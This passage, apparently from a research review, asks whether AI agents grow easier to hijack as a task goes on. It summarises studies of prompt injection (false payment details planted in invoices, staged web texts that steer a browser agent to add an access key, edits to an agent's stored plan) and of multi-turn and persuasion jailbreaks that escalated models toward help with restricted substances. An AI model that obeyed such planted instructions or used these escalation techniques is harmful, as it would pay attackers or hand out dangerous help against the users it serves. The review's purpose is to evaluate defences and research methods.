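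Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, meaning that agents behave as if some parts of their surroundings deserve more trust than others. The user may have contributed to this effect by telling the agent to look over the project, including any documentation, before starting. The README was therefore probably among the first files the agent read, so its high success rate could partly reflect timing.

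An instruction's position within a text also matters. Moving it from the start to the end raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 39.5% to 51.2% in the tool-use tasks. Against GPT-5.4, the same move raised the rate from 2.3% to 5.7% in office work, but only from 12.6% to 13.0% in coding. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found in *ToolHazard* that injections worked better near the end of a tool result. Commitment can't explain this, because the agent has done the same work wherever the instruction appears in the text. A more likely explanation is that the end of the text is closest to the point where the model writes its next action.

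Researchers studying timing can easily mistake the effect of an injection's closeness to the target action for an effect of commitment. The newest tool result comes last in the agent's prompt, so an injection the agent has just read is about equally close to the next action at step 2 and at step 15. But the action the attacker wants may come much later. If the agent reads the Brightwell invoice first and pays it fifteen steps later, the text from those steps separates the false account number from the payment. If it reads the invoice just before paying, almost no text separates them, and the attack might work better for that reason alone.

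Guo and colleagues tested the effect of reading order in an office task that used four services: Slack (chat), GitHub (code), Confluence (a wiki) and Jira (an issue tracker). Their 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4 covered all 24 possible orders, so that each service appeared equally often in each position.

| When the agent read the injected source | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
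| Second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

This is the best available test of timing, and success doesn't rise as the agent reads more. The choice of service made a bigger difference, with success ranging from 1.4% for Jira to 6.9% for Slack. But the test covers only one task, and the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. Reading three other sources is also a much weaker form of progress than writing a plan and drafting a ledger entry.

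In a separate comparison of coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed 23.8% of the injections it read in short tasks, 12.2% in medium ones and 10.7% in long ones. This is the opposite of what we'd expect if long tasks made agents easier to redirect, though the short and long tasks also differed in content.

Agents showed no visible reaction to most failed injections. GPT-4o ignored 81% of them and explicitly refused fewer than 1%, while GPT-5.4 ignored 67% and refused 33%. These figures don't show whether agents ignored the instructions because they were already committed to their own tasks or because they would have treated the text as irrelevant at any stage.

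Some newer models obeyed the fixed injections so rarely that it would be hard to study the effect of timing on them. GPT-5.6 followed at most 0.6% of the injections in any of the three settings, and Claude Opus 5 at most 2.6%. Stronger attacks might make such a study possible. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model whose text succeeded a third of the time against GPT-5.4, on a set of tool-use tests where standard attack templates never worked against it.

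Mou and colleagues used longer tasks, averaging 15.6 steps, and found that injections worked better when the agent encountered them earlier. This counts against the idea that a long history makes agents easier to redirect. But an early injection stays in the trajectory for the rest of the task, so it has more chances to affect an action. Mou and colleagues judge each attack by the final state of the environment, so a delayed success counts as much as an immediate one.

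Results from agents that work through screenshots are mixed. *VPI-Bench* (2025) compares malicious messages that appear in the agent's first screenshot with ones that appear later, such as in the last email in an inbox. Late messages worked better on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and early ones on Sonnet 3.7.

### Hijacking a browser agent halfway

*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack designed to take over a browser agent in the middle of a task and then let it finish. The tests use simulated websites and file systems where the agent has to move through a series of pages or folders to find an answer. The attacker plants up to three pieces of text along a route to a restricted area. The first directs the agent towards the second, which presents the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the user's task. The third is an instruction to enter the restricted area, do what the attacker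 wants (such as adding an access key on GitLab) and return to the user's task.

With DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as the agent, WebTrap achieved its full goal in 16 of 24 long GitLab tasks, 14 of 24 medium ones and 12 of 24 short ones. A simpler attack with one planted text succeeded in 14, 6 and 7, respectively. In a larger set of long runs that also included Reddit tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's in 48% of WebTrap runs, so the user would often have had no reason to suspect anything. The figure for the next best attack was 17%.

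Attacks succeed more often in long tasks, as COMMITMENT would predict, but the difference for WebTrap is only four tasks out of 24. Longer tasks also give the agent more pages to read and the attacker more decisions to influence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of completed work.

To look for a cause, Liu and colleagues gave the agent ready-made navigation histories of different lengths, some on the correct path and others on a wrong branch. Longer histories of both kinds generally made the agent more likely to continue in the same direction, a tendency they call action inertia. Longer wrong-branch histories also made it better at recognising that the path was wrong, probably because the file names became more distinctive. An agent that can tell its path is wrong and still continues nearly fits the definition of plan commitment.

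However, as correct histories got longer, the agent more often misjudged them as wrong, so it was losing confidence in a path it should have kept. Liu and colleagues argue that both tendencies help the attacker, because an agent that doubts its own route is easier to divert and then keeps going along the new one. That is plausible, but these tests measured how the agent continued and judged a history, not whether it would obey an injection. The link to WebTrap rests on the attack also succeeding more often in longer tasks.

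Removing parts of the attack gives more direct evidence, but it has the same problem as the raw figures in Rashidi's study. Without the first planted text, full success on the long GitLab tasks fell from 67% to 33%. The agent might have built up less momentum, but the first text also directs it along the attacker's route, which ends at the third text. Without those directions, many agents may never have reached the third text, which told them what to do. A test for momentum would need every agent to read the third text.

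### Changing the plan itself

An attacker who can edit an agent's stored plan can redirect the agent without persuading it to abandon the plan. Patlan and colleagues' attacks on Agent-E worked this way. Agent-E's planner writes a list of subtasks and checks progress against it after every step. The attackers inserted their own steps into this list once, just after the planner first wrote it.

Without defences, plan injections and injections from web pages succeeded more than 80% of the time on Agent-E and on Browser-use, which has no separate planner. Patlan and colleagues then added safety guidelines to the system prompt and marked web content as data, which sharply reduced the success of web-page injections on Agent-E. Plan and memory injections still succeeded up to 46% of the time on Agent-E and up to 63% on Browser-use.

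This is strong evidence that agents need to protect their stored plans, but it doesn't show that loyalty to a plan makes them easier to persuade. Suppose the Brightwell agent's plan says to pay the account ending in 1220, and an attacker changes this to 7731. The agent will now pay the attacker if it follows its plan, even if it has no attachment to finishing it. An attacker exploiting that attachment would leave the plan unchanged and put the false number on the invoice, hoping the agent would be more likely to accept it in order to finish the plan. Patlan and colleagues also made their change at the start, so completed work played little part.

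A stored plan has more influence on an agent than a web page does, but Agent-E still did not carry out every step inserted into its plan. In a set of privacy tests, it never carried out inserted steps that were unrelated to the user's task. Steps on the same subject as the task succeeded 35.6% of the time, and steps that led to the attacker's goal through a plausible intermediate task succeeded 53.3% of the time. The abstract gives this last gain as 17.7%, but it is 17.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about half.

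### Gradual attacks and extra chances

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentLAB* that diverting an agent gradually works better than giving it the malicious instruction all at once. Their one-shot attack is a message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. Their gradual attack splits that task into smaller actions and links them to the user's task over up to five turns.

| Model | Gain (percentage points) | One-shot attack | Gradual attack |
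|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 36.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.4 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-3 | 11.2 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.1 | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The gains for Llama-3 and GPT-5.1 are large, but the gradual attack also uses different wording, fits the user's task better and gives the attacker more opportunities. An attacker model rewrites its text in response to what the agent does, and in one example the planted text imitates messages from the user and the system. Any of these differences could raise the success rate even if the agent's earlier steps had no effect on its behavior.

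Extra attempts alone could account for a good part of the gain. If GPT-5.1 had a 2.1% chance of obeying each of five independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 10% of the time. The turns of a gradual attack aren't independent, so this is a rough estimate. Jiang and colleagues found that success rose with the number of turns allowed, reaching about 80% against GPT-4o with five. This result can't separate the effect of the agent's earlier compliance from that of giving the attacker more chances to find something that works.

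The benchmark's headline success rate for GPT-5.1 also looks wrong. Jiang and colleagues report an average of 69.9% across five kinds of long attack, but the five rates they list average 60.2%. For the other models, the stated averages match the listed rates. The error doesn't affect the comparison with one-shot attacks.

### An experiment that would isolate commitment

A direct test of COMMITMENT would hold constant the instruction, its place and its distance from the next action, and vary only how much of the work the agent had done itself. In the Brightwell example, the agent would always read the invoice immediately before paying. It would have done fifteen, ten, five or none of the preparatory steps itself, and a colleague's report would cover the rest, as in the earlier two-run comparison. If COMMITMENT is right, the agent should pay the account ending in 7731 more often when it has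 done more of the preparation.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that would suit this experiment. It replays the recorded tool calls from an earlier run up to the first step where the injection is in the agent's context, and checks that the rebuilt prompt exactly matches the original. The agent then continues from that point many times, always with the injection in its prompt, which removes the problem of runs that end too early. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models.

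Inserting the injection at different points in one long task would be simpler but less informative. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) uses this design with legitimate messages, which supply information missing from the user's request after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. On one group of tasks, information about the goal raised the score from 0.40 to 0.78 when it came at the 10% point, and helped less when it came later. A late message may have less effect because the agent resists it, or because too little of the task is left for it to change. An experiment on commitment should therefore measure whether the agent *tries* to obey the injection, and keep the amount of remaining work the same across conditions.

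It would also need many more cases than most of these studies have. Detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30% with 80% power takes about 290 independent cases per condition. Rashidi had seven runs in which the agent read the injection at the second position. Repeated continuations from one history would help estimate the success rate for that history, but wouldn't replace testing a range of tasks.

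No one appears to have published an experiment on whether agents are easier to redirect later in a task. The reading-order test by Guo and colleagues comes closest, but they varied how much the agent had read and did not test an agent that had planned and carried out most of a task itself.

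## Agreeing to a small request before a larger one

Conversations with chatbots are easier to control in experiments than long agent tasks, and they provide better evidence that a model's earlier replies can change its later ones. In the largest experiment, three models helped with a restricted request 47% of the time when the user simply asked, and 83% of the time when the user first asked for something similar but easier to grant. The cause is much less clear, and the content of the earlier answer may matter more than having agreed. The result is also only loosely related to COMMITMENT, because an agent halfway through a job for its user hasn't agreed to anything a stranger wants.

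### The effect in people

The foot-in-the-door effect is that people are more willing to grant a large request after granting a smaller related one. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported it in 1966. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the 1966 experiments, in which people who had put up a small sign in favour of safe driving were much more likely to accept a far bigger one later.

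A common explanation draws on Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has put up the small sign concludes that they care about road safety, so refusing the large one would seem inconsistent.

In *Foot In The Door*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to language models by asking milder questions before harmful ones. This succeeded on 83.9% of 60 harmful questions, averaged over eight models from 2023, while asking directly succeeded about 5% of the time. But their example sequence also moved the question into a work of fiction, which they list elsewhere as a separate jailbreak technique. The high success rate therefore doesn't show that a tendency towards consistency was responsible.

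### Two persuasion studies

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran a much larger and better controlled test, which the journal PNAS published in May. They asked three reasoning models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for help with making six regulated substances. They tried seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the co-authors. Commitment, their name for the foot-in-the-door technique, was one of these, alongside principles such as authority, scarcity and shared identity. For each principle they wrote one version of the request that used it and one that didn't, and ran every combination 500 times:

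$$3 \text{ models} \times 6 \text{ substances} \times 7 \text{ principles} \times 2 \text{ versions} \times 500 = 126{,}000 \text{ conversations}$$

Newer models often hedge, so Meincke and colleagues scored each answer as no help, partial help that left out key details such as quantities, or full help. A language model did the scoring, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. The headline compliance rates count partial help as compliance.

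Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, about a third of the total gain. The other six principles raised compliance by about 12 percentage points on average. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

The absolute rates are weak evidence of how safe the models are, because Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot and kept only substances for which the models sometimes helped and sometimes refused. This selection makes an effect easier to detect, but the same technique might raise compliance much less for requests that models almost always refuse.

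In Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026), Meincke and Shapiro explain that compliance falls sharply when a newer model detects a persuasion tactic, so they had to word the tactics more subtly. An ordinary attempt at persuasion might therefore do worse than these averages, or even reduce compliance. The researchers also used only English prompts.

An earlier study by much the same team, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found larger effects on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model without a reasoning step. Across 28,000 conversations, the seven principles raised compliance from 33% to 72%. For commitment, the summary gives an increase from 10% to 100%, while the detailed results give 19% to 100% for one of the two requests, insulting the user. The two starting figures are consistent if 10% is the average for both requests and, without persuasion,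 the model almost never granted the other request, which was for help making a restricted substance.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, takes the smaller effect in 2026 as good news about newer models. That may be right, but the two studies also used different requests, wordings and scoring. The 2026 baseline for commitment was already 47%, so the technique could add at most 53 points. It added 36, bringing the rate to 83%. All three models in the 2026 study came out in 2025 and have newer successors, so the 83% isn't an estimate for current models.

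Meincke and colleagues describe their controls as similar in length, tone and context to the persuasive versions. That fits most of the examples they published, but not the one for commitment. Its control is the request alone, while the persuasive version adds an earlier exchange in which the model answers an easier question about a related substance. The comparison shows that the earlier exchange has an effect, but not which part of it is responsible.

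### Escalation over many turns

Multi-turn jailbreaks extend the same idea to a longer conversation. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced an early example, Crescendo, in 2024. The attacker begins with harmless questions and keeps referring to the model's previous answers, so that each request goes only slightly further than the last.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested an automated attack that moves from small requests to larger ones over several turns. It succeeded 64% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and 54% of the time against a version with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Circuit breakers had cut the success rate of a range of single-prompt attacks to about 4%, so a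 defence that works well against one-off requests may offer little protection against gradual ones.

Weng and colleagues designed a jailbreak around the foot-in-the-door effect. Its requests become more harmful over up to twelve steps. If the model refuses one, the attack either inserts a request of intermediate severity or gets the model to revise its last answer to comply more fully. Averaged over seven models, the attack succeeded on 94% of the requests in one benchmark and 91% in another. The best competing multi-turn attack succeeded on 59% and 55%, and the best single-prompt attack on 75% and 61%.

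Weng and colleagues then removed parts of the attack. With both ways of recovering from a refusal removed, success fell from 98% to 59% on Llama-3 and from 92% to 75% on Llama-3.1, so the escalating requests alone account for much of the attack's success. Removing only the revision of earlier answers reduced success on Llama-3 to 79% but made no difference on Llama-3.1. Their own replies therefore seem to influence some models more than others. The drop on Llama-3 doesn't isolate this influence, though, because asking for a revision also directly pressures the model to comply.

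Weng and colleagues also found that answers became more harmful over the course of the attack, with scores rising from 2.3 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. They take this as a sign that the model's safety training weakens as the conversation goes on. But the later requests were for more harmful material, so the scores would show the same rise even if the model's willingness to help never changed.

Echo Chamber, a newer attack, depends even more on the model's own text. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who avoids stating the harmful goal and gets the model to expand on parts of its earlier answers. Across 12 tasks and seven models, Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of runs, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo and 9.5% for a well-known single-prompt attack, although Crescendo did better on the fraud tasks.

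Alobaid and colleagues attribute the success of Echo Chamber to a bias towards consistency, but their experiments don't test this because they don't include a comparison in which the same text came from somebody else.

### More turns or more attempts

A longer conversation also gives an attacker more chances. *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Alobaid and colleagues, argues that some multi-turn attacks may work no better than repeating a single-turn attack many times. If so, the high success rates would not show whether earlier agreement has an effect.

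*AutoAdv* (2025) shows how much this could matter. It reports a success rate of 86% for attacks with up to five turns and 35% for single-turn ones, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and the wearing down of the model's defences. But five independent attempts at 35% each would do slightly better than that:

$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^5 \approx 0.88$$

Repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent, because a model that firmly refuses once will probably refuse again. Simple repetition would therefore achieve less than 88%, but the comparison still can't show that the conversation itself helps. A fair test would also give the single-turn attacker five attempts.

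Some attacks also remove refusals from the conversation. Weng and colleagues delete a refused request before trying another, and Alobaid and colleagues often edited and resubmitted a rejected message in their manual tests. This gives the attacker more attempts and leaves a conversation in which the model appears always to have complied. If models tend towards consistency, an earlier refusal should make them more likely to refuse again, but results obtained with these methods would not show that effect.

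Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much the number of attempts matters by running five multi-turn attacks under the same limits. The original settings allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, while the tighter limit allowed ten, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They also measured success when three different automated judges all had to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table gives success rates in per cent.

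| Attack | Model | Original settings | Tighter limit | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | GPT-4o | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Crescendo | GPT-5 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Weng and colleagues' attack | GPT-4o | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Weng and colleagues' attack | GPT-5 | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |

The tighter limit made little difference to these two attacks, though it halved the success rate of another attack, ActorBreaker, against GPT-4o. The choice of judge mattered far more. When all three judges had to agree, Weng and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o lost about four fifths of its apparent successes. Requiring unanimity may be too strict, but the 94% average almost certainly overstates how often the attack produced what the attacker wanted. Crescendo's success rate fell much less under both changes, although it worked only about a quarter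 as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with one another, and even their tighter limit allowed retries. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares multi-turn attacks with single prompts, allowing one attempt each, and reports more success with the multi-turn attacks. This counts against the idea that extra attempts alone explain the difference. But a separate attack generator wrote the single prompts, so the multi-turn attacks may have succeeded more because they were better worded.

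This objection applies much less to the persuasion experiment. In the published example for commitment, the user makes the restricted request only once, whether or not the easier question comes first, so the rise from 47% to 83% can't come from repeated attempts. Repetition and lenient judging are good reasons to distrust the highest figures for long jailbreaks, but they don't explain the basic foot-in-the-door result.

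### Why an earlier answer might matter

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from training text in which people often follow through on their commitments, and that human feedback then rewards models for being polite and cooperative. On this account, agreeing to the small request itself makes a model more likely to agree to the larger one.

A simpler possibility is that the model continues a pattern. In a transcript where the assistant has answered the last question in full, the most likely continuation is another full answer. This explanation doesn't depend on commitment, so the effect should occur even if someone else wrote the earlier answer, as long as the transcript attributes it to the assistant.

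The content of the earlier answer could also make compliance more likely, because it contains relevant chemistry and serves as an example of how much detail is acceptable. A model that has just explained how to make one substance needs to add little to give partial help with a related one, and partial help counts as compliance. The earlier question may also make the user look like a chemistry student with a general interest in the subject.

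The commitment control can't separate these explanations, because the bare request lacks the agreement, the pattern and the content. In the 2025 test of scarcity, the user first asked for help with an unspecified task, and the model said yes. In the control version, where the user had said there was no time limit, the model then granted the insult request 13% of the time, compared with 19% for the bare request in the commitment test. A general promise to help apparently wasn't enough to raise compliance, which counts somewhat against the idea that models try to stay consistent with having agreed. However, the remark about unlimited time may have had its own effect.

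The 2026 test of reciprocity suggests that relevant content may not be enough either. In the published example, the user supplied instructions for making an easier related substance in both versions of the request. Compliance was 24% in the control version and 31% in the persuasive one, lower than the 47% for the bare request and far below the 83% when the model had written the related answer itself. Again this is only suggestive, because Meincke and colleagues didn't design the principles to be compared with one another, and a user who arrives with a set of drug instructions may arouse suspicion.

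Bullwinkel and colleagues found contrary evidence. They trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless answers using the model's internal activity, and applied it to the final answers of five successful Crescendo conversations. The classifier generally rated the same answer as less harmful when more of the conversation came before it. Pasting the whole earlier conversation into a single user message gave almost the same result, and the attack generally still worked. For this model, presenting the earlier answers as its own seems to have made little difference.

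Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations but had a much smaller effect in others, where the user's questions probably mattered more. The sample is small and comes from one old model, and the classifier may have picked up some other difference between long conversations and single requests. But the result fits with *M2S* (2025), which converts multi-turn attacks into single prompts and reports that they remain effective.

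The experiments by Weng and colleagues also suggest that the content of the conversation matters more than the model's earlier agreement. The attack still worked well when they kept only the last few steps of an escalating conversation, but much less often when they kept the early steps and then jumped to the final request. The model had a record of cooperation in both cases, but its latest answer was close to what the attacker wanted only in the first. The conversation histories also often worked on models that hadn't written them, although testing models on histories from elsewhere raises separate questions.

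Overall, the evidence fits an effect of nearby, relevant examples better than a general drive to be consistent. The low compliance in the reciprocity test is the main result that doesn't fit. A direct test would put the same restricted request after four earlier exchanges of equal length:

| Earlier exchange | What a high compliance rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model answers an unrelated harmless question | Agreement or a pattern of answering is enough |
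| The model answers a related, easier question | The usual foot-in-the-door effect |
| The user pastes in that same related answer | Content is enough, whoever wrote it |
| The model refuses the related question | Content and agreement aren't needed, and an earlier refusal doesn't carry over |

Comparing the second and third exchanges is the same kind of test as comparing two versions of the Brightwell case, one that presents the preparatory work as the agent's own actions and one that presents it as a colleague's report.

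### From a persuasive user to a stranger's text

*Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024) tested the foot-in-the-door technique as a prompt injection. The agents wrote a short thought before each action. The attacker's text, delivered in a tool result, contained a harmful instruction either alone or with a harmless request, such as doing a sum. Averaged over four models, the harmful instruction succeeded 41.9% of the time alone and 76.4% of the time with a harmless request. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.1%.

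The agent read both requests together, whereas Freedman and Fraser's participants had already put up the small sign when they heard about the big one, so this result may not show that a small concession to a stranger makes an agent more likely to grant a large one. Nakash and colleagues found that putting the harmless request first in the text raised success by 13.1 points compared with putting it last, while having the agent carry it out first added only 4.6 points. Every arrangement succeeded more often than the harmful instruction alone, even when the harmless request came last in the text and the agent was to do it last.

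An action the agent hasn't yet taken can't commit it to anything, so something else must cause much of the gain. A harmful instruction may be harder to notice when it is one item in a list of errands.

In a further test, Nakash and colleagues inserted a thought into the agent's reasoning in which it planned to carry out only the harmless request, a calculation. The harmful instruction then succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% without the inserted thought. This result comes closer to showing that the agent is influenced by its own record. But by planning to do the stranger's calculation, the agent also accepts that the stranger may give it instructions, and it then needs no separate reason to follow the harmful one. An attacker who can only plant text on a web page also couldn't normally insert such a thought.

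Appeals to consistency can also work without any earlier concession. Consistency was one of seven persuasion principles in the web-agent benchmark by Korgul and colleagues, and accounted for 17.9% of all successful attacks. Each principle had the same number of runs, so about 31% of the consistency attacks must have succeeded, compared with 25% of attacks overall. The agents hadn't agreed to anything beforehand, so the sense of commitment came entirely from the attacker's wording. Researchers who use such wording late in a task could therefore easily mistake its effect for an effect of the agent's history.

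The persuasion studies also tested jailbreaking, which is a different failure from obeying an injected instruction. A technique that makes a model more likely to discuss restricted chemistry with its user doesn't necessarily make it more likely to follow instructions injected into a document.

The earlier agreement is also with a different person. The Brightwell agent is preparing the payment because the bookkeeper asked it to, and it has conceded nothing to the attacker. A real foot-in-the-door attack would start with a small request from the attacker, perhaps a line on the invoice asking the agent to put a particular reference on the payment. A later email would ask it to use the new account. If this worked, it would show that obeying a stranger once makes an agent easier to manipulate, whereas COMMITMENT is a claim about the agent's work for its user.

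The mechanism could still carry over to agents, because an agent's earlier outputs stay in its trajectory just as a chatbot's replies stay in the conversation. This is most likely when the attacker can make several requests over time, for instance by exchanging emails with the agent or controlling several pages it will visit. An attacker who plants one piece of text in advance can't adapt to the agent's replies, and can't delete a refusal and try again. If the agent rejects one instruction from an invoice, that rejection stays in its trajectory and might make the agent more likely to reject the next.

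## Whether agents hold to a plan or goal when things change

An agent can be wrong to keep following a plan when the facts no longer support it, but the user usually needs it to keep its goal when other people try to change it. If Brightwell Paper closes the account ending in 1220 and the supplier database confirms it, an agent that keeps trying to pay into that account is holding to its plan too firmly. If the account is still open and a string of emails urges the agent to pay somewhere else, the bookkeeper wants it to keep paying into the same account.

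An agent has to respond correctly to both new facts and outside pressure, and it learns of both in the same way, by reading text. Experiments suggest that models working alone usually abandon a failing plan, and that newer models mostly keep to their goal under pressure. They do worse when their trajectory already contains many steps in the wrong direction, but none of the experiments clearly shows that it matters whether the model took those steps itself. Most of the experiments also had no attacker, so they are only indirect evidence about COMMITMENT.

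### Investing in a failing division

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested in it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, people learned how a company division had done after being funded, then divided a second sum. They were most likely to keep funding a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted this experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and ran 6,500 trials across four studies. In the first study, the model played a financial executive who invested $10 million in one of two divisions and later had $20 million to split between them. In half the trials, a predecessor had made the first investment instead. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

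| Who chose the division | It did well | It did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41M | $4.65M |
| A predecessor | $14.19M | $5.18M |

The model gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money, and slightly less if it had chosen the division itself. Staw found that people gave a failing division more if they had chosen it. But the model's small difference may not be due to who made the choice, because only the model that had chosen for itself was told that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, which could have made it more cautious.

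The model might also have recognised a famous experiment and known the sensible answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this with a similar sunk-cost experiment that used both textbook and invented scenarios, and named the effect in some prompts but not others. gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect in any version. In a different experiment, it went along with a wrong majority in 83% of trials when the prompt named the effect being tested and in none otherwise, so it wasn't simply avoiding textbook human errors.

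Older models gave similar results. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) scored GPT-4o on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment and −0.43 for status-quo bias, which means it tended to prefer change. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that most models also differed from people in a game designed to study persistence in goals that are better abandoned. We therefore can't assume that models have picked up this human bias from their training text.

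### Advisers, pairs and a man with a divorce

In the second study by Barkett and colleagues, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other. The results include a rate of "support" for each proposal.

| How the division had done | The vice-president's plan | "Support" |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Reinvest | 5.6% |
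| Well | Switch | 85.8% |
| Badly | Reinvest | 0% |
| Badly | Switch | 12.6% |

The meaning of "support" is unclear. If it means agreeing with the vice-president, the model usually approved of leaving a successful division and rarely approved of leaving a failing one, which makes little sense and contradicts the first study. If it means recommending more money for the original division, three of the rates are reasonable, but the fourth would mean that the model almost never recommended reinvesting in a successful division when the vice-president wanted to. All four rates would make sense if "support" meant recommending a larger share for the original division than the vice-president had proposed, but Barkett and colleagues don't describe such a measure.

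The study's overall figure, that the model supported escalation in 26% of cases, has the same problem because it includes 429 cases that the study elsewhere describes as support for switching away from the original division. On either of the first two readings, the model never supported reinvesting in a failing division when the vice-president proposed it, but the study supports few other conclusions.

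In the third study, two models exchanged three rounds of messages before investing. When the models were equals, 249 of 251 pairs escalated (99.2%), compared with 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one model made the decision and the other only advised. This suggests that discussion between equals can make a bad investment more likely, perhaps because each model tends to agree with the other.

However, every pair was responsible for the first investment. Without a comparison with pairs that had inherited it, the result can't show that loyalty to an earlier choice was the cause. The amounts invested don't help either, because the reported averages are inconsistent. The paper lists the average share given to the consumer division as 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, which are the same as the two escalation rates. Those averages would make the overall average about 0.73, but the paper gives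 it as 0.487.

In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. The executive had stock options tied to that division, an insecure job, a divorce under way and a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave this declining division 68.95% of a $50 million budget, even though its rival was growing.

This is better evidence of role-play than of commitment. The model had made no earlier choice and only read that its character had. Some of the character's interests also gave him a reason to favour the division, regardless of his past choice. The study had no control group in which the character lacked these interests, so it can't show which part of the backstory mattered. Many of the 2,000 trials also produced identical answers. The reported quartiles imply that at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and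 another quarter exactly 83.60%, so the very small p-value mostly shows that the model responded to one prompt consistently.

The result implies that a developer who writes a system prompt about a loyal employee with a pet project may get an agent that defends the project. But it gives no reason to think that an ordinary agent becomes attached to its own plans during a task.

### Dead ends in a search

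In the investment studies, the model's past is only a few sentences in a prompt. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested agents with a history of actual search steps. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations, and asked questions that took four linked documents to answer. One question was which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. The correct route started from the delegation the curator belonged to. Another route started from the event's organising committee and led to an organisation unrelated to the answer.

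Some agents started with ten ready-made search steps along the wrong route. Others started with ten steps of about the same length through irrelevant documents, and others with no history. Each then had 12 tool calls to find the answer. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having switched to the right route if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from that route. The table shows five of the nine models they tested this way.

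| Model | Switched after irrelevant history | Switched after dead-end history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 24% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

With no history, every model switched every time. The dead end badly affected Qwen3-Next, but most models still switched in the great majority of runs. The results with irrelevant history rule out the history's length as the main cause. But agents that didn't switch may have been obeying the prompt, which told them to continue the investigation from where they had left off. After ten steps about the organising committee, an agent could reasonably take that as an instruction to keep looking into the committee.

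Xiao and Yu also tested whether it matters who did the earlier work, which is close to the comparison needed to test COMMITMENT. They summarised the dead-end steps in notes and described the notes as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's. They detected no difference for any of the ten models. Qwen3-Next switched 8 percentage points less often when the notes were described as a previous assistant's, the opposite of what we would expect from commitment, though this could be chance.

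This is weaker evidence against commitment than it sounds. For Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was exactly zero, and the confidence intervals match those from comparisons in which every run switched. The notes probably didn't keep these two models from switching, which would leave no effect for ownership to strengthen. Yet Opus 5 failed to switch in 15% of runs when the same dead end appeared as its own tool calls. It may treat tool calls, but not notes, as its own work, or full search results may influence it more than one-line summaries do.

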